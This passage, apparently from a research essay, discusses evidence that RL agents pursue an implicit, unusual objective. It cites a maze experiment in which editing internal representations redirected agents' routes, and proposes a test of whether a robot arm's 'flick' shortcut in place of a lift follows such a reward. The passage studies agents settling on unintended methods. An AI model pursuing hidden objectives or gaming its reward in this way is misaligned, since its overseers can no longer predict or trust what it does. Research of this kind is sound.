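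The remaining key question is whether the agent's behaviour follows its implicit reward when that reward changes. It is the only one researchers have tested directly, and the result supported the unusual-objective reading. When Bastankhah and colleagues changed the representations in a maze, the agents' routes changed to match. Agents that now avoided one room found another way to the goal without being shown one, which also gives some support to the claim that they choose their means.

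Neither group reports intervening in this way on the robot arm, where the result would bear directly on the flick. In half of the runs, researchers could give the goal's representation to states in which the block rests against the wall, and in the other half to states in which it hangs in the air. If the objective reading is right, the first half should produce more flicks and the second more lifts, given enough seeds. If the proportions were the same in both halves, the implicit reward would explain why the arm explores but not which method it settles on.
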